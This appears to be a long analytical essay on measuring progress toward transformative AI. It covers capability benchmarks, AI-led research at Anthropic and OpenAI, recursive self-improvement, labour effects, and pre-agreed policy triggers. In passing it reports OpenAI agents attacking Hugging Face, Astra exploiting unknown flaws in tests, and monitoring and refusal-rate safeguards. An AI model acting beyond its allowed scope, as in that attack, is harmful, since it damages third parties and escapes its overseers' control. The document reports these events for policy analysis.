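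Training widens the gap because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Tests favour the same kinds of task, so METR's November update includes work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

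OpenAI's *Research acceleration* uses internal data to estimate how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

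Fitting METR's curve to these figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges, gives a rough time horizon for real work:

| Success rate | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

In October, the 50% horizon was about one-eighteenth of the 40 hours on METR's tests, but it had been doubling about every five months, not much slower than on those tests. The 80% horizon had barely moved. Naam, a critic of forecasts based on METR's chart, focuses on the 80% horizon, which he puts at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, and argues that the gap between tests and reality is growing fast. The gap at 50% has grown only slightly, and the 80% figures in the table are less reliable because they lie far outside the two-to-eight-hour range of the data.

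OpenAI's figures may understate progress. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate harder work, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. Naam also raises his OpenAI estimate to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks, which no agent could complete.

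METR's tests showed a time horizon of about two hours for o3 in April 2025, roughly 18 months before OpenAI's agents reached a similar level on the company's own research. If that delay held, test scores would give about a year and a half of notice of what AI can do in practice. However, one company's experience is weak evidence for a general rule, and the delay could be longer in fields where success is harder to check than in programming.

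### Getting more warning from tests

The simplest way to keep measuring progress is to prepare a harder test before AI systems reach the maximum score on the current one. Sarma and colleagues favour a collection of tests that reach this limit at different rates, including some with new questions every month and some that generate problems automatically. However, measuring long tasks gets expensive. Timing three people on a single month-long task would take about 500 hours of skilled work. At some point, measuring what AI does in actual jobs will be more practical.

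Keeping test problems private makes it less likely that a model has already seen the answers. GPT-4 guessed a missing answer option in MMLU questions 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. Privacy helps only if AI developers can't see the problems either. OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who contributed problems were not told this until the day OpenAI announced a score on it.

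Using several measures protects against the quirks of any one, provided they don't share the same flaws. Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By a rule of thumb that Naam describes, five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so these rates imply a doubling every 3.7 to 4.3 months. That agrees well with METR's trend, but the rule comes from METR's data, and all these measures are weighted towards work that a computer can mark. A success rate on real tasks would be a more independent check.

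Capability tests can't warn the public about a system whose scores stay inside the company. Developers usually publish results when they launch a product, so a system could be far ahead of anything public for months. *Beyond benchmarks* (Mogensen and Stockton) reports a proposal by Ajeya Cotra of METR that companies publish their highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, for example every three months. If horizons double every four months and a company keeps its best model private for six months, the true horizon grows to 2.8 times the last published figure. With quarterly reports, it could grow to at most about 1.7 times that figure.

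Including unreleased models raised METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving from about 1.7 times the pace before October 2025 to about 1.9 times, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the index behind this estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily judge the improvement for themselves.

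Companies have commercial reasons to keep such results private. Cotra thinks publishing only an industry-wide figure would hide little, because there are so few leading developers that people could guess each one's results. Companies could instead report in confidence to a government agency, but she doubts that a small agency without enough technical staff would interpret the evidence quickly, or that the public would believe its warning if nobody else could see the data. OpenAI also wants the law to require public reporting, at least for signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Even with a fixed reporting date, companies could still choose flattering tests or postpone an awkward one until after the deadline, so the rules would have to specify which tests to run and when.

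## Late signals of transformative AI in research automation and the economy

Evidence from real work comes later than test results but should be closer to proof. One kind would be AI systems taking over the research that improves AI, which happens inside a few companies. Sarma and colleagues consider this automation the most relevant leading indicator of rapid capability gains. The other kind would be a shift in jobs, productivity and economic growth, which would be visible in public statistics, but only once the transformation has begun.

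### The share of AI research that AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research its AI model, Claude, performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human in the loop). Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes levels 3 and 4, the two that matter most at present. At level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

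Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research work in February and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. AI had therefore automated nearly all, about a quarter or none of the work, depending on which level counts as automation.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Anthropic had passed that mark by August if substantial automation starts at level 3, but not if it starts at level 4. An S-shaped curve through the February and August figures for level 4 would pass 50% in October, but two points are too few to trust such a curve. The figures also cover only one company, while the threshold applies to the whole field.

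The ratings are also fairly subjective. Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and used its own models to rate the work. The index would rise if those models began to rate the same work more highly. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method.

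### From automated work to faster progress

Later in September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document on a new model's abilities and risks) found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. According to Zvi, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. This is compatible with the jump in the index, which measures the share of the work that AI leads rather than how fast the work as a whole gets done.

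Write $a$ for the share of the work that AI speeds up and $s$ for the factor by which it does so. If the tasks have to follow one another, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-a) + a/s}$$

a relationship known as Amdahl's law. If Claude did its 26% instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work instantly. Work at level 3 presumably speeds up too. With invented factors of 3 for the work Claude leads and 1.5 for the 64% on which it collaborates, the overall gain is about 1.6.

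When AI speeds up some parts of research, the parts it can't speed up limit overall progress. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder. Experiments also need computing power, which better AI assistants don't provide.

Newer evidence suggests a larger speed-up. On 5 November, METR published its assessment of Anthropic after about 11 weeks with the company's internal data and staff. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae reports that METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and it attributes about 80% of it to AI, though with much uncertainty.

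In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, the threshold now looks to have been crossed. If it requires AI alone to double the pace of progress, Anthropic's own index gives a figure slightly below it. Progress on that index was 1.9 times as fast as before, and if AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, its contribution alone gives about 1.7 times. METR's wider range gives about 1.2 to 2.6 times, which includes values on both sides of a doubling. The baseline is also uncertain, since METR warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration.

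### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Faster progress could be a one-off gain or the start of a process that feeds itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call acceleration self-sustaining if AI alone is enough to keep speeding up AI progress, with no growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. Better training methods make models more capable, and more capable models help find the next improvement. In simplified notation, this loop sustains itself if

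$$r \times e \times k > 1$$

- $r$ is the return to research, the percentage gain in training efficiency from 1% more research effort.
- $e$ is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on Epoch's Capabilities Index.
- $k$ is the number of points gained when training efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7 (one unit on a natural-logarithm scale).

Cunningham and colleagues set $r$ at 1 because training efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set $k$ at 6.5, based on the past relationship between computing power and index scores. With these values, the loop sustains itself if each extra index point adds at least 15% to research effort.

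To estimate the actual figure, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff said AI had made them four times as productive. They spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives about 9% per point. This is probably too high, since people tend to exaggerate how much AI helps them. The product of the three terms is then about 0.56, so with outside inputs fixed, an initial improvement would eventually level off at about 2.3 times its original size.

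The conclusion could easily reverse. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which training efficiency improves tenfold a year. With the same growth in research effort, $r$ would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the survey's 9%. But if research effort has been growing faster than they assume, $r$ would be lower and the threshold higher. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months, which Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge implies much faster growth in effort.

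Staff have since reported larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure from a few months earlier. A twelvefold gain over 16 points would just reach the 15% threshold, but the newest model presumably scores higher than Opus 4.8, so the gain per point is smaller. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because employees answered with little thought and faster individuals don't make the company faster by the same amount.

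A self-sustaining loop could also be a false alarm for transformative AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI, from broad ones, which matter to the economy. AI could improve quickly at optimising code and solving mathematical problems while remaining mediocre at work that is harder to check. Or the loop could produce only a brief burst of progress. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI can improve only one of them, it can at most halve the total.

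### Measuring productivity without relying on opinions

Surveys of AI companies' staff are easy to run but hard to interpret. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. Its objections included the sample size, the framing of the questions and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

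Counts of code can overstate research progress. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Cunningham and colleagues note that lines merged per engineer per day also rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Some of that code may be worth less than what engineers would have written before. Readers discussing a model by Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that useful code could at most double if coding took up half of a researcher's time and every unit of progress needed coding and other work in fixed proportions.

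Mogensen and Stockton report that Cotra prefers to measure the share of code changes that AI has both mostly written and mostly reviewed. If Claude wrote 80% of the code and people still reviewed all of it, this measure would be zero. It would rise only once the company trusted AI to review AI-written code, so a rise should be harder to mistake for heavy use of AI as a tool for writing code. A rise wouldn't prove that the AI's work was good, because a company in a hurry could drop human review too early. Cotra would also track how much authority companies give AI systems over higher-level decisions.

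She also wants many more randomised trials, including trials that companies run on their own staff. METR's 2025 trial, in which developers worked more slowly with AI while believing the opposite, shows why. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes the design:

1. METR recruited 16 experienced developers, each with several years of work on a large open-source project.
2. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features.
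3. METR randomly divided the tasks into those for which the developer could use AI and those for which they could not.
4. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

Before they started, the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but it slowed them down. Each developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between people can't explain the slowdown. But the sample was small, and all the participants knew their projects unusually well, which may have left less room for AI to help.

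A later METR trial, with results published in February 2026, suggested that AI sped developers up instead. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial spent about 18% less time on tasks with AI, though the uncertainty ranged from 38% less to 9% more. By then, some developers were withholding tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for half of all tasks and does nothing for the rest, an average saving of 25%. If developers withheld half of the tasks that AI helps with, the measured saving would be only 17%. Trials can therefore become less reliable as AI becomes more useful, unless participants have to submit all their tasks.

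### Jobs, productivity and growth

AI companies' revenue should move earlier than any national statistic. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. If such companies earned 0.1% of the world's income, eightfold annual growth would bring them to 1% after 13 months and 10% after 27. At the 2024 rate, each tenfold increase would take about two years. Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a test score because it shows that customers are paying, but firms may pay for experiments they later abandon.

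Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no impact on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, which implies about 0.6% fewer workers. These averages don't suggest that a transformation is close, but executives may not be good at forecasting one.

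The job figures for young workers look more like a warning. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analysed records from the American payroll company ADP for *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

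ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the same year that the US central bank raised interest rates sharply and technology companies ended a hiring boom. Both would have hurt many of the same young programmers. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compared workers within the same firm, which removes any shock that affects all of a firm's staff equally, but not the effect of a firm cutting costs by hiring fewer beginners. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab, also in 2025, found no discernible disruption across the US labour market as a whole. Both findings can be true because young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce.

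Suppose such a fall had an 80% chance of appearing if AI were replacing junior staff and a 40% chance if it were not. The likelihood ratio would be 2, making the fall slightly weaker evidence than the hypothetical early signal in the first section. More time should help separate the causes. If interest rates caused the fall, the gap should shrink as hiring recovers, and if AI caused it, the losses should spread to older workers and other occupations. But anyone who waits for this evidence loses much of the advantage of noticing the fall early. Disputes like this one are partly why some people argue that no undeniable sign will come.

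In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus designed tests for a singularity, a point after which advances in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply. Whether one can happen depends mainly on how well information technology can substitute for labour and other ordinary inputs. If it substitutes well, ever cheaper computing can keep raising output, but if the economy still needs the other inputs in fairly fixed proportions, the scarcest of them limits growth.

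An economy approaching a singularity should show several changes together, including faster productivity growth, a rising share of income going to the owners of capital, and information technology making up a rising share of that capital. Nordhaus concluded from the data he had that a singularity was not near.

The tests may give little warning. In a standard growth model, suppose that capital substitutes for labour slightly better than in the usual textbook case (an elasticity of 1.25) and that capital per worker grows by 5% a year. Capital's share of income would rise from 40% to only about 42% in ten years, a change that ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. If capital per worker grew by 50% a year, the share would reach about 60% over the same period, but growth that fast would already be obvious without the test.

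Growth figures have the same weakness. Suppose quarterly growth, expressed as an annual rate, normally varies around 2% with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. Under the refined alarm formula from the section on past cases, an alarm set to allow one false alarm every 25 years would take about two years to detect a rise in average growth to 4%, and about one quarter to detect a rise to 10%. In both cases, the alarm would come after growth had already accelerated.

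### The time left after AI automates research

If AI fully automates AI research, how long would it take for society to change? Published estimates range from months to decades, partly because they start and end at different points:

| Source | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* scenario | AI that outperforms the best programmers | Superintelligence | 9 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | Full automation of AI research | More than three years' worth of AI progress | Under a year (about 60% likely) |
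| Cotra | AI better than the best experts at all remote work | Automation of physical work | A year or two |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Useful new methods | Adoption across the economy | Decades |

The first row comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts. In its 2025 scenario, AI reaches the programming milestone in March 2027 and superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) that December. Adding the same nine months to Kokotajlo's more recent forecast of an automated coder in mid-2028 would put superintelligence in spring 2029. The scenario is only one possible course of events, however, and it assumes that each generation of AI greatly speeds up work on the next.

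Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought treat that assumption as uncertain in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their model's results depend on how much automation speeds up research at first, how quickly new improvements become harder to find, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. They estimate only about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would happen in one year. That estimate is partly guesswork, because nobody has observed fully automated research.

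Other obstacles could lengthen the wait. Cunningham and colleagues point out that better algorithms may need larger training runs to be useful, and that local opposition caused at least 20 American data-centre projects to be cancelled in the first three months of 2026. METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the assessment and has little confidence in this conclusion.

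Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that inventing methods, turning them into products and getting people to use them are separate processes, so faster invention need not lead to faster adoption. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In medicine and other fields where errors are dangerous, organisations also need time to gather evidence that a system is safe. The argument is strongest in these fields and weaker for software firms, which can change their methods in weeks.

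The transformation requires both new capability and adoption, so the time available to respond is the sum of the two. Suppose a government's response takes 27 months, including the reporting delay. If rapid progress takes nine months and adoption takes one year, the response would come six months too late. If adoption took ten years, the response would be ready more than eight years early. Slow adoption wouldn't help a government prevent the misuse of a single dangerous system, however.

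### What outsiders can see

Companies see signs of research automation first, and secrecy gives everyone else less warning. METR based its estimate partly on three unreleased Anthropic models, the first of which finished training in July and the last in September or October. None was public when METR reported on 5 November, so the first had been kept from the public for over three months. If progress had doubled in speed, that delay would cover progress that previously took more than six months. If the signal came nine months before the event, the delay would use up at least a third of the lead time. Someone who looked only at released models could still have argued, as Zvi concedes, that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate.

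Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that a company might not want to share its figures on research automation, or even collect them, because it would bear the commercial and regulatory risk alone while its rivals disclosed nothing. They suggest agreements within the industry, or having a government help companies share information.

A public agency could collect the data in confidence, as central banks do from commercial banks. Companies would probably tell it more than they would publish, and it could compare their data. It would face the staffing and credibility problems described in the previous section. Cotra objects that researchers are still working out which measures matter and need to argue about them openly. She asks how hard it would have been to contain COVID-19 if governments alone had seen the key data.

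The best argument for keeping some of the evidence private is that publishing it could speed up everyone else. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepts that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap. This is a good reason to withhold the causes of the speed-up, but not its size. A rival could learn very little from a figure such as 1.9 times about how to achieve it, and that figure is most of what a government needs to know how fast to respond.

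Companies could therefore publish the size of the speed-up and the share of research that AI leads at fixed intervals, and give the technical details confidentially to an agency or independent evaluators who can check the figures. METR's work at Anthropic is close to this arrangement. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they provide access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But Anthropic took part voluntarily and could limit what METR examined. Globaia reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR reached any conclusions. A legal duty to report would make it harder for a company to withdraw just as the figures became alarming.

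## Agreeing in advance which signal triggers which response

Even if companies published every figure on research automation, people would still have to agree on which figures should trigger action. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that no sign would settle this in time. He wrote that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general abilities at the human level. AGI could arrive well before society changes, but his argument applies to any event whose signs people can dispute.

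### Why there may be no fire alarm

The argument has four steps:

1. People hesitate to act on an ambiguous danger in front of others, because they are afraid of looking foolish.
2. A fire alarm removes that fear. Alarms go off so often without a fire that they are weaker evidence than smoke coming from under a door. But everybody knows that everybody else has heard the alarm, so leaving is no longer embarrassing.
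3. No development in AI will have this effect until AGI itself exists, because people will be able to argue about what each one means.
4. Anyone who waits for an undeniable sign will therefore wait until it is too late to do much.

The evidence for the first step is a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Among students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. The experimenters also tested eight groups of three ordinary students, and in five of them nobody reported it. If each student had been as likely to report the smoke as those who were alone, somebody would have done so in 98% of such groups.

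Crowds don't always suppress action. Skeptoid, a podcast, describes a later study of videos of real public conflicts in three places. At least one bystander stepped in about 90% of the time, and most often when the crowd was largest. The two results are compatible because, with ten bystanders, a 21% chance that each person acts gives a 90% chance that somebody does. Smoke is also easier than a fight to mistake for something harmless, and so are most signs of transformative AI.

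Yudkowsky supports his claim that the signs will stay arguable with examples from history. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argues that a technology arrives when the best-informed people know enough, and most experts are not among them. Researchers also tend to judge how far away AGI is by how hard their own work feels, and it always feels hard because they move on to something else once it becomes easy.

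Yudkowsky describes a conference panel where most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He concluded that their confidence about the distant future was not based on any model of how AI progresses.

That is a fair criticism of the panel, but the historical cases are weaker evidence. Yudkowsky picked Wright and Fermi because they were wrong, so their cases can't show how often experts fail to notice that a technology is close.

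### Do people need an alarm?

Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, disputes both the account of how alarms work and the claim that people need one. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person sitting with actors did not leave even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and left readily once someone in a vest told them to go.

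Grace thinks alarms get people out of buildings by waking those who are asleep and by giving nervous people something to point to besides their own judgement. In schools and dormitories, alarms also show that somebody in authority wants everyone to leave.

People often deal with dangers without any such moment. A few scientists worried about early experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms), and concern grew until it led to the Asilomar conference, although other scientists remained opposed to the end. In 1976 a report by the US National Academy of Sciences supported the theory that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and several national bans followed. In Grace's account, each person who speaks up makes it less embarrassing for the next person to do so.

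She also doubts that the smoke experiment reveals a bias. Three people who all find the smoke unremarkable have more evidence than one person does, and there was no fire.

Grace's examples have the same weakness as Yudkowsky's, because she remembers the dangers that people eventually acted on. Gradual concern also helps only if it grows faster than the danger, and Grace admits that it isn't obviously adequate for AI. But she points out that people build alarms. Somebody decided in advance how much smoke should set off the siren, and that everybody should leave when it sounds. A person who writes such a rule long before any emergency doesn't look frightened, and neither do the people who later follow it. Yudkowsky may be right that AI has no fire alarm, but the reason could simply be that nobody has built one.

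### The prediction and the events of 2026

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace this research deliberately. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

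The reaction looked a lot like the gradual build-up that Grace describes. The letter had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,300 by the time Fist and Khan discussed it in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. In September, Amodei published an essay calling on companies to slow the rollout of increasingly powerful AI, and other industry leaders joined him (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

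John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that he signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Yudkowsky said that such common knowledge, where everyone knows that everyone knows, would be missing.

The signatories still disagreed about what should follow. One OpenAI researcher said he didn't know what form the tools should take. A Google employee thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis. Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that people could sign without believing the time had come to slow down, because the request was only to prepare. There was open opposition outside the industry. By mid-September, Axios had reported Donald Trump saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong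 and smart president.

Some of the most senior people in the field now raise the alarm in public, which counts against the idea that embarrassment would keep people quiet. But these events fit the prediction that the signs would stay disputed and that no agreement on action would follow. Nobody can yet test whether this disagreement will last until just before AGI, because nobody knows how close AGI is. The prediction is also hard to refute because Yudkowsky allowed for growing alarm shortly before AGI, so he could count the letter in his favour if AGI came soon.

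### How to write a trigger

A trigger is a signal for which people have chosen a response in advance. Setting one lets people argue about what the evidence would mean before much depends on the answer, but it doesn't make the evidence stronger.

Yudkowsky suggests a thought experiment that shows why this could help. In it, everyone gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years and agrees on the right policy at that probability. If acting would then feel much easier, the real obstacle was a lack of agreement rather than doubt about the date. A trigger is meant to create that agreement, at least among the people who have to carry out the policy.

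A usable trigger needs six parts. The table gives an invented example for a government that wants independent testing of AI systems to be compulsory before they can do month-long tasks:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | 50% time horizon, which an independent evaluator tests every three months, including on unreleased systems |
| Safety margin | A factor of 8 below the 167 hours in a working month |
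| Threshold | 21 hours |
| Responsible person | A named minister, who must decide within 14 days |
| Response | Bringing an already drafted testing law into force |
| Review date | Every six months, and whenever the evaluator changes the test |

The safety margin makes the trigger go off early enough for the response to be ready. Write $X$ for the level by which the response must be working, $I$ for the time between tests, $D$ for the reporting delay, $R$ for the response time and $d$ for the time the measure takes to double. If a reading could be too low by a factor of $m$, the threshold should be

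$$T = \frac{X}{m \times 2^{(I+D+R)/d}}$$

Suppose the reporting delay is one month, the response takes four months (including the minister's 14 days), and the horizon doubles every four months. The horizon could cross the threshold just after a test, so the government must also allow for the full three months until the next one. The total is eight months, during which the horizon doubles twice, growing by a factor of 4. The evaluator's reading could also be half the true value, given how rough METR's estimates are. The margin is therefore a factor of 8, and the threshold is 167 hours divided by 8, or about 21 hours.

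Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 21 hours |
| Tests every month | 30 hours |
| Exact measurements | 42 hours |
| Horizon doubles every 89 days | 13 hours |
| Response takes a year | 5 hours |

More frequent or more accurate tests let the government wait for a higher reading before acting. Without them, it needs a safety margin, so it acts sooner than necessary. The trigger goes off at least four months early if the reading is exact, and at least eight months early if the reading is twice the true value.

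AI has probably already passed the 21-hour threshold in this example. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and GPT-6 Astra may have reached about 40 hours by September. A four-month response that began in December 2026 would be ready in April 2027, about when the earlier extrapolation from Astra reaches month-long tasks. If the response is worth making at all, the government would have no reason to wait for another reading.

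A trigger also needs somebody whose job is to notice it. OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). A rule requiring the company to halt such a test within 24 hours of a break-in would have taken effect a week late. Organisations that receive warnings also need a named person to read them, as shown by the Medicare email, which sat in an inbox for tip-offs.

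Triggers need to be reviewed because the measures they rely on change. METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% when METR revised its tasks, and a revision like that could set off a trigger without any change in AI. But a review also gives people a chance to relax a trigger just before it is met. One safeguard would be to let stricter thresholds take effect immediately and looser ones only after six months.

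Publishing a trigger can change how companies behave. Sarma and colleagues describe how Moore's law began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became a target that the whole industry planned around. A published threshold could similarly help companies and governments plan, but it could also give a company another reason to postpone an awkward test. The example relies on an independent evaluator for this reason.

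The signatories of the July letter chose no measure, threshold or response. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy research organisation, favour steps that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be overstated. Dawn Song of Meta, one of the signatories, argues that nobody can reliably build the necessary capabilities during a crisis, according to *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* in The Indian Express. That is a good argument for drafting the testing law now, whatever threshold a government later chooses for bringing it into force.

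### What OpenAI did before it was sure

Some AI companies have already written triggers for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

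On 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests on Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level of ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, lists what it did on that weaker signal:

- It began to tighten security, with isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights.
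- It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter rules.
- It monitored Astra whenever the model acted as an agent, including in training, so that staff could interrupt risky actions.
- It undertook to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

Confirmation came 26 days later, on 1 September. By then, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra had used two previously unknown flaws in one test and, in another, built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file. If OpenAI had waited for this evidence, the work would have continued for weeks under weaker controls. The early steps were fairly easy to undo, so they would have made sense even if Astra had turned out to be less capable.

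OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks that summer, but in response to the Hugging Face attack, which did not involve Astra. That attack had already caused harm, and it led to a broader halt than the warning about Astra did.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company still released Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming that the model had reached the Critical level. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round the rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would have had to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI decided that its safeguards were sufficient, but this was a matter of judgement, and the company wanted to sell the model.

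The framework's lower level, High, could serve as an earlier trigger for responses that take longer to carry out. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, about seven months before Astra reached Critical. A government that had started a one-year response at that point would still have finished about five months after Astra reached Critical.

### A pledge that did not last

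A company can also abandon a planned response before the signal that would trigger it appears. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reason was competition, since a company that pauses alone can fall behind while others keep advancing AI.

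That reasoning has some merit. Suppose a company is two months ahead of its closest rival and pauses for six months. The pause delays the world's most advanced AI by at most two months, and for the remaining four months the rival, which may be less careful, is in the lead. With a lead of eight months, the company could pause for six and still be ahead. But the new condition makes a pause least likely when competition is closest, which is also when companies have the strongest reason to cut corners.

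The case supports Yudkowsky's doubt that institutions that fail to prepare now will start behaving sensibly when a clearer sign appears. Anthropic had prepared, at least on paper, and still withdrew the commitment when keeping it seemed to require too great a sacrifice. OpenAI's quick response in August is evidence against his view, although it required much less sacrifice than an open-ended pause would.

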